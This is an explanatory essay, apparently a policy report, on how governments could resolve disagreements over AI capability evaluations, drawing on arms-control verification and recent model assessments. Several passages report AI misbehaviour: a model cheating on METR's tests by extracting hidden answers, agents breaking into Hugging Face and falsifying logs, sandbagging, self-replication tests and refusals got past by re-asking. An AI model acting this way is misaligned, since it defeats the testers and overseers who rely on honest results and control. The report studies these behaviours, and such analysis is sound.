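# Who Decides When States Dispute the Result of an AI Capability Evaluation

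## What a dispute over an AI evaluation would be about

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, run under stated conditions. Companies that train large models run these tests before release, and so do a few government bodies, called national evaluators. These include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. They test for abilities that worry governments, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If states ever agreed to ban models with such abilities, the test results would have legal consequences. Two governments could test the same model and report different results, and no international body today has the power to settle such a disagreement.

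To test whether a model can attack a network, engineers build a simulated network of computers cut off from the internet, plant weaknesses in it, and set a goal, such as copying a file from the innermost machine. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into commands, passes the replies back, keeps notes on what the model has already tried, and stops the run when the time or the budget runs out. A scoring program then looks for the copied file. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the run and report the success rate.

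The rate depends on both the model and the testers. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A model that keeps losing track of the passwords it has found may get much further if testers give it a place to write them down.

A behavioural threshold is a treaty limit defined by what a model can do. The main alternative is a limit defined by how much computation was used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Computation is easier to check, since chips, running time and electricity leave traces. But developers keep learning to get the same ability out of less computation, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed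 computation limit. The drafters of a behavioural threshold specify the danger directly, but somebody then has to establish whether a given model presents it.

### Why a warhead is easier to count

Nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with physical objects that an inspector can visit and count. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and their hosts opened its front section so that the inspectors could count the objects inside, which were covered to hide their design. The number of warheads on the missile did not depend on which side counted them or how hard the inspectors tried.

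A claim about a model's capability is a claim about what it would do in circumstances that may not have arisen yet. One success proves that the model can do a task at least sometimes. A failure proves much less, because the fault may lie with the model or with the testers, and nobody can try every prompt and every tool. Evaluators can therefore establish the minimum a model can do, but the maximum is much harder to establish. Unlike a warhead in a silo, a model can also become more capable while its weights, the numbers that make it up, stay the same. If somebody writes a better harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, the model may do in June what it could not do in January.

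Warhead counts also relied partly on agreed rules. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry many more, because bombers ordinarily have no nuclear weapons aboard and inspectors would have had nothing to count. The figure was exact because the two governments had agreed on the rule. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise fix the simulated network, the harness and the number of runs in the text, and treat the result as the measure of the model's capability. As with the bombers, the agreed figure could then differ from the real ability.

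AI models are in one respect easier to test than warheads, because testers who have a copy of the weights can run the same test a thousand times. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 without needing Beijing's permission, because anyone can download the models. When a developer keeps the weights to itself, outside testers depend on the access that the developer or its government grants.

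### State A and State B

Suppose a treaty forbids AI models that complete a specified simulated network attack in at least 50% of runs. State A's laboratory tests a model from State B and reports 6 successes in 10 runs, while State B's laboratory tests the same model and reports 3 in 10. The treaty forbids the model under State A's result but not under State B's.

Newspapers would probably report State A's complaint as a single claim, that its laboratory's result of 6 in 10 shows State B has broken the treaty. That claim assumes answers to four different questions, and evidence that settles one may not help settle the others.

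The easiest question to settle is what the model did in the test. Each laboratory should have a log of every command the model issued and every reply it received, and outsiders can read those logs. They may find that in a run counted as a success, the model reached the file through a fault that the builders of the simulated network never intended, or that a run counted as a failure was really a crash of the harness. They may also find that the two laboratories had different versions of the model. These are findings of fact about what happened or what somebody measured, and they don't include a judgment on whether State B broke the treaty. In this case the logs could easily confirm both laboratories' results, because a success rate of six in ten at one laboratory does not contradict a rate of three in ten at the other.

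Logs cannot show what a model could do if it were tested better. State A can say that State B's laboratory did not try very hard and had every reason not to. State B cannot refute this with its logs, which show only what its laboratory tried. State B may answer that State A's laboratory gave the model so much extra training that it ended up testing a different model. A result of 6 in 10 is also not necessarily the most the model can achieve, since another team with better tools might get 9. This kind of argument has no natural end. Evaluators stop when they run out of money or time, or when they have done as much testing as a rule requires. If a treaty has no such rule, each side can choose its own stopping point.

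Two governments could accept every log, agree on what better testing would show, and still disagree about whether the model crosses the line as worded. The treaty sets that line at 50% or more of runs, without specifying who conducts the runs, which harness they use, or how many are required. The percentage might refer to the ten runs that took place, or to the rate the model would show over a very long series, of which ten runs are a small sample. Companies also train their models to refuse requests for attacks, and it is unclear from the wording whether the treaty forbids a model that could complete the attack but refuses to. These are questions of interpretation that more testing will not answer, and lawyers can contribute at least as much to them as engineers.

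A finding of non-compliance, the formal decision that a state has breached its obligations, has to settle whether State B is at fault, even when the model clearly exceeds the agreed limit. A private company may have trained the model. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, set out the general rule that a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to that state breaches one of its obligations. A company's conduct is not ordinarily attributable to the government of the country where it is based. A treaty can partly address this by requiring each government to prohibit its companies from doing what it has itself agreed not to do, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The dispute is then about whether State B met that requirement. Alternatively, someone abroad may have downloaded the model and trained it further,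 in which case the prohibited version exists but State B never had it.

### Measuring, judging and enforcing

Existing arms control treaties divide the work of answering these questions into measuring, judging and enforcing. Measuring means running the test or inspecting the site and reporting the results. In an international organisation, the technical secretariat, its permanent expert staff, does this. Judging means deciding whether the reported facts amount to a breach. A political council usually does this. It is a smaller body of member states that votes on what the secretariat reports, such as the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Enforcing means acting on that judgment, with measures ranging from a demand that the state withdraw the model to the loss of its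 voting rights or economic sanctions.

What the model did in the test is clearly a question for the measurers, and whether State B is at fault is clearly one for the judges. It is harder to say who should decide how much elicitation a fair test requires. That choice may decide the dispute between State A and State B, even though it looks technical and experts would want to make it. A rule that takes the best performance any competent laboratory has obtained favours State A, while a rule that takes the model as its developer supplies it may favour State B. A council that left the choice to its secretariat would therefore hand over much of the judging too. If the council kept the choice, member states would be voting on how to run an experiment whose likely result they could already guess.

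Without an organisation, each government would do all of this itself. State A would measure in its own laboratory, judge in its own cabinet and enforce with its own trade restrictions, and State B would not recognise any of it.

### The position in December 2026

No treaty in force sets a behavioural threshold for AI models, and no international body can rule on whether a model has crossed one. Researchers and campaigners have published draft treaties, but no government has signed any of them. The two leading AI powers began a dialogue a few months ago, but testing is only a small part of it.

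A few days before Xi Jinping came to Washington in September 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a proposal for the two countries to flag AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi and Donald Trump agreed to it at their summit. According to the White House account in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), they agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence". The talks between the two countries are therefore called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. They were to convene by November, according to a White House statement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

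States use an incident channel to report events that have already happened, so it is more modest than a rule about capabilities. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA cited a recent example in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Because a break-in has a victim and usually leaves traces even when the intruder tampers with the logs, Washington and Beijing could discuss one without first agreeing on what any model can do.

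They would still need a threshold. Triolo expected both governments to need domestic systems that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking to the same broadcaster, thought the two sides would concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that puts a hospital out of action. An agent that enters a foreign system and damages nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The two thresholds differ even though they apply to events that both governments could investigate afterwards.

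The first public mention of testing as part of the dialogue came on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the speech that day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes from the prepared text, in which Bessent said that the two sides expect to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to do the same for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems".

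If that exchange takes place, testers in a case like that of State A and State B would know more about each other's methods. They would probably find it easier to explain a gap between 6 in 10 and 3 in 10, and might avoid some gaps altogether. But Bessent said only that he expected an exchange of practices, which would not require either government to accept the other's result or open its own models to the other's testers. He also warned his audience that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

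Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes this as a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would hold back American innovation. It adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent gave the most definite account, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent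 says* (2026), a Reuters report, that the presidents agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement.

That is a rule about who makes a decision, so no test of a model's abilities would show whether a state had kept it. Neither the AsiaOne report nor the KJZZ report mentions a session of the dialogue or an agreement on how to test a model. The presidents were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

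In the interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent also said that US laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. This is already an accusation by one state about another's models, but it does not specify a model, a test or a threshold. There is also no body where the United States could prove the accusation or China could contest it.

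## Why competent evaluators reach different results on the same model

Even if State A's and State B's laboratories are both honest and skilled, one could report 6 successes in 10 and the other 3 in 10. Chance would explain part of that gap, but testers also make choices before and after a test. In 2026, some of those choices changed published results by far more than chance would.

### The harness

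ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Its tasks are simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026 and published both results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

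The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history when space runs short. Very little of the gap is explained by the different reasoning-effort settings used for the two scores. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Adapter.

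OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with the same two memory features turned on. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. OpenAI uses both features in its own products and wants testers to use them too. ARC Prize argues that its Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison across companies because the interface is shared, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. It now publishes both scores, clearly labelled.

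Someone ranking companies needs to use the same harness for all of them, while a government worried about misuse has more reason to care about the best harness available, since an attacker would use it. Published comparisons also tend to leave out which harness produced each score. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the Standard harness. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but he does not mention in the quotation that this result came from the Adapter.

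### The scoring rule

Testers can agree on what happened in every run and still disagree about which runs count as successes. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

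METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval that ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because little evidence remained on the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. A treaty limit of 24 hours would have allowed the model under METR's usual rule and forbidden it under the other two.

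METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It did conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. None of the rules for scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. If the attempt counts as a success, the model gets credit for software work it did not do. The choice is harder still in a hacking test, because much of hacking is finding a way in that nobody intended.

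Honest evaluators can disagree over how to score the same results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), published by AISI, reports that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The same ten attempts therefore score 30% by attacks finished and 69% by average steps completed. If a treaty banned any model that gets "at least halfway", its drafters would need to specify whether that means finishing half the attempts or completing half the steps on average.

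### Elicitation effort

Testers using the same harness and scoring rule still decide how long a model may reason, how many attempts it gets and what instructions it receives. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so more effort did not always help. A laboratory that tried only the low setting could in good faith report less than a third of the best score.

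Prompt wording also affects scores, though usually less. For the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US evaluator CAISI used a short prompt from the model's Chinese developer, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

Testers also have to decide how to give models an equal chance when some cost far more to run than others. AISI and CAISI both set budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, such an attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If testers gave each model the same amount of money instead, they could run V4 Pro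 about 70 times for each run of Opus 4.5. That comparison is probably more relevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Comparisons between models seem to be more robust than the scores themselves. AISI first gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then used 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each Chinese model still matched the same American models. This consistency is useful for ranking models, but less so for applying a behavioural threshold, which is a fixed score.

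### The version tested and its safeguards

A model's name may cover several versions. OpenAI, for example, gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

Safeguards complicate this further. Companies train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they also run separate programs that detect and block such requests. For its July report, CAISI tested the American models with these programs switched off to measure the most the models could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed the same practice. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 therefore describe versions that the public cannot use. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 without such programs, but anyone who downloads that model gets the same version.

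CAISI left the trained refusals in place for every model, although people who hold the weights can remove them. AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and got past the refusals by asking again. If a treaty forbids a model that "can" carry out an attack, State A would want the refusals removed before the test, while State B would want to test the version it released. Either state's laboratory could describe its choice as the realistic one.

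CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in a compressed form that Z.ai appears to offer its users. To check the setup, it first reproduced the scores Z.ai had published on two benchmarks. It warned that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results.

### Deliberate underperformance

A low score may also be false because the model did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do badly on tests it recognises, or a model could detect that it is being evaluated and hold back. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating raised its score instead, but METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation.

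METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A low score could therefore settle a dispute only if State B gave that access to State A or to someone both states trust.

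### CAISI and DeepSeek V4 Pro

All of these choices except sandbagging came up in the closest thing so far to an interstate dispute over an AI evaluation. On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its results for V4 Pro, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released with open weights, so anyone can download it. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and placed it about 8 months behind the leading models of the day. CAISI read DeepSeek's own figures as showing that the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly 2 months earlier.

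CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held-out tests, whose tasks are not public. Developers train models on internet text, which can include public tests, and a model may then repeat memorized answers instead of working them out. The held-out tests were PortBench, which is CAISI's own, and ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to ARC Prize. ARC Prize has let a few outside parties handle the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

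| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewrite a tool in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert-level science questions | 79% | 72% | 74% |
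| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve school competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To turn results like these into one rating per model, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

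p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of success p is one half. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ try the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

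CAISI then set the scale so that a 200-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about 3. (In July it gave the equivalent figure of 400 points for a factor of 10.) Tripling the odds less than triples the success rate. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1, and one rated 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1 and solves it 75% of the time. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, the stronger one would solve it 25% of the time.

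V4 Pro scored 800 points, give or take 28. Opus 4.6 scored 999, so its odds of success on any given task should be about three times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so its odds should be about 14 times V4 Pro's.

The rating uses one number for a model's ability in every field, which does not describe V4 Pro very well. Opus 4.6 was rated 199 points higher, so it should have done better everywhere, but it scored below V4 Pro on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. CAISI also weighted the five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

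CAISI then calculated the figure of 8 months by identifying GPT-5 as the American model closest to V4 Pro in overall ability and counting the months since GPT-5's release.

### Two months, eight months and the figures between

AISI estimates a smaller lag for Chinese open-weight models, 4 to 7 months, but only in hacking. The 7-month figure is for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5 months older, on AISI's short tasks. On The Last Ones, a network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

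A third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, also combines many benchmarks through item response theory. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) estimates that since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the gap between open and closed models on that index has been roughly 3 to 7 months.

| Source of the figure | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
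|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | V4 Pro with American models | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch's index, as Brand and Lambert read it | Open models with closed ones, since R1 | Many benchmarks combined | 3–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

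These figures can all be correct. A model may be further behind in abstract puzzles than in hacking, and a range that covers many open models since early 2025 need not fit the model DeepSeek released in April 2026. Months are also an awkward unit for ability, because the same gap in ability amounts to fewer months when the leading companies are improving quickly.

The American and British evaluators, CAISI and AISI, agreed when they tested the same model in the same field. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and AISI found the same on its short tasks.

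### The critics' objections

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who write a newsletter on open models, argued that three benchmarks account for most of the gap CAISI reported. The table supports this. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. On the other six benchmarks, it leads on four and is never more than 5 points behind. Brand and Lambert also objected to each of the three because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest, outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI calculated the ARC-AGI-2 score differently from the public leaderboard.

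The complaint about estimation is probably the least serious, since item response theory was designed to compare students who have not all answered the same questions. The concentration in three tests, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, is harder to interpret. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are the held-out tests, so DeepSeek's model would do worse on them if it had learned some public answers in training. In PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the model works through a harness, and Brand and Lambert think CAISI's harness was too simple. They want evaluators to use the harness that each model was trained with, and prompts written for that model. Neither learned answers nor a poor harness could explain all three results. V4 Pro may simply be worse at these tasks. Its poor result on AISI's long network attack also suggests this, although AISI had not tuned its setup for V4 Pro either.

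Of the two critics, Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert accepts that the benchmarks are imperfect but expects a larger gap. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) had already called CAISI's scores for an earlier DeepSeek model on SWE-Bench Verified "off by a wide margin". CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budget.

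CAISI gave all the models the same harness and token budgets so that their results would be comparable, which is also ARC Prize's argument for its Standard harness. It ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap. It also committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. An evaluator can still commit to tests that it expects to favour one side, but there is no evidence that CAISI did so.

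Other critics looked at who runs the evaluator. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap it reports between American and Chinese models with a roughly steady one on an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis. By its own description, the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is tasked with assessing the systems of American companies and of "adversary" countries, representing US interests abroad and helping secure American dominance of international standards. In an earlier evaluation, of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published capability scores alongside a measure of how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's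 senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

This would give State B an easy reply to any result State A produced, even without examining the logs, though it does not show that a score is wrong. Private evaluators face a similar problem. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, although it says the review did not change its conclusions.

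Beijing does not seem to have replied officially to the U.S. government's published evaluation of V4 Pro. Its responses to two later American moves against the same industry were not about test scores. In September the Commerce Ministry rejected an accusation that DeepSeek and other companies had copied abilities from American models by training on their output, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. The next month Washington ordered federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek's tools. In People's Daily's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson objects to "overstretching the concept of national security".

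Private measurements would not have settled the matter. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at 3%, down from 9% in May. Late that month, 박 (2026) wrote in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index. When Tom's Hardware published *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* a few weeks later, the same model was 18 points behind, at 47 against 65. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had changed its method and Anthropic had released a stronger model.

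Even an agreed figure might not decide much. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

### What counts as self-replication

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that two AI models had passed the "self-replicating red line". Many researchers regard self-replication as a danger sign, because people could struggle to shut down a model that can copy itself to other machines. The Fudan team counted a trial as a success when the model created a separate, working copy of itself without human help. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. Neither was among the strongest models of the time, and OpenAI and Google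 had rated their own stronger models as low risk for self-replication.

AISI defined the ability more broadly. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, divide self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the weights out of the system holding them, installing that copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tests, or on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. It could rent computers from a cloud company, for example, but the models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. AISI concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. In December 2025 it reported much higher success rates on such tests, but cautioned that models were still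 unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

METR has instead asked whether a model is likely to pose a risk by replicating outside anyone's control. It judged this unlikely for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for further small improvements on it. When METR later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it treated that model as one such improvement.

AISI could accept every trial the Fudan team recorded without changing its own conclusion, because copying files a model can already access is only part of what AISI means by self-replication. Under Fudan's definition, a treaty against self-replicating models would have forbidden Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which people around the world had already downloaded. A treaty that forbade only models able to complete all four parts of AISI's definition under real-world conditions would probably have forbidden none of the models AISI tested in April 2025.

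## Evidence both sides can accept, and who gathers it

When two laboratories get different results because they used different methods, the natural next step is to repeat the test together under conditions both governments agreed on in advance. Someone has to hold the model, write the tasks, run them and keep the records, and whoever does any of these jobs could bias the result. Governments have faced most of these problems before in disputes over chemical and toxin weapons, including one in which a single government gathered nearly all the evidence.

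### Yellow rain

From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying their villages with a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that his government had physical evidence. A leaf and stem from Cambodia contained high levels of three trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce. The US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Laos and Vietnam. The next year it told Congress that attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan had killed more than 10,000 people.

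The toxin result came from a university laboratory in Minnesota, which later found trichothecenes in several more samples. A chemist at Rutgers University also found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. But the US Army's own chemical laboratory and Britain's laboratory at Porton Down tested dozens of samples and found no trichothecenes.

The yellow spots on the leaves turned out to be mostly pollen. US officials suggested that the attackers had added it to help carry the toxin into people's lungs. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee droppings. The grains were hollow, as pollen is after a bee has digested it, and they came from plants that local bees visit. Southeast Asia's wild honeybees fly out in large numbers to defecate, and in 1984 one of these yellow showers fell on Meselson's team in Thailand.

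The United Nations appointed experts to investigate, but they could not reach the sites of the alleged attacks, so they interviewed refugees in Thailand and Pakistan. In 1982 they reported that the allegations were unproven, but that they could not disregard the circumstantial evidence that someone had used toxic chemicals. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and the State Department still defended it in a 2005 fact sheet. Some researchers also think that attacks of some kind took place, because bees can explain the yellow spots but not necessarily everything the refugees described.

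Better chemistry could not have settled the matter by then. Refugees, resistance fighters and journalists had carried leaves across borders, often long after the event, and nobody could show where a leaf had been in the meantime. The Americans had few samples from places without reported attacks, so they could not say how much toxin the local moulds produce naturally. Soviet scientists had none of the Cambodian leaf to test.

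### How the OPCW has a sample analysed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses most of these weaknesses in its sampling rules. Inspectors from the OPCW's technical secretariat take the samples themselves if they can reach the site. They seal and number each container and record its chain of custody, meaning everyone who holds it afterwards. The inspected state may keep part of every sample, or take a duplicate, so it can run its own analysis and challenge the official one. If the inspectors send a sample away, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse it.

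To get onto the list, a laboratory first needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Outside auditors check its methods, equipment and record-keeping. It then takes the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which the organisers send it soil, water or other material containing small amounts of undisclosed chemicals related to weapons. The laboratory has 15 days to identify the chemicals and must support each identification with two different analytical techniques. It needs at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests, and it fails if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there. Designated laboratories must keep taking the tests, and the OPCW suspends those that do badly. The United States, Russia and China have all had laboratories on the list.

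When a real sample arrives, the OPCW's laboratory splits it and sends the portions to outside laboratories along with control samples. One control may be clean, while another contains a chemical the OPCW has added. The analysts see only code numbers. If they find nerve agent in the clean control, or miss the chemical in the other, the OPCW knows not to rely on their remaining results.

Control samples can become part of a dispute. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the material from the OPCW, implying that Britain had blamed the wrong chemical. Within days, the head of the OPCW told its Executive Council that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample prepared by his staff and had nothing to do with Salisbury. He could say so because his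 staff had recorded what went into each vial. Such records limit what a government can plausibly deny, but they do not prevent arguments over what the evidence means, as the dissent over the OPCW's later report on Douma in Syria showed.

### What carries over to AI

Some of this would be easier with AI models. Anyone with the weights can make a perfect copy, so every laboratory could have its own, and testing would not use it up.

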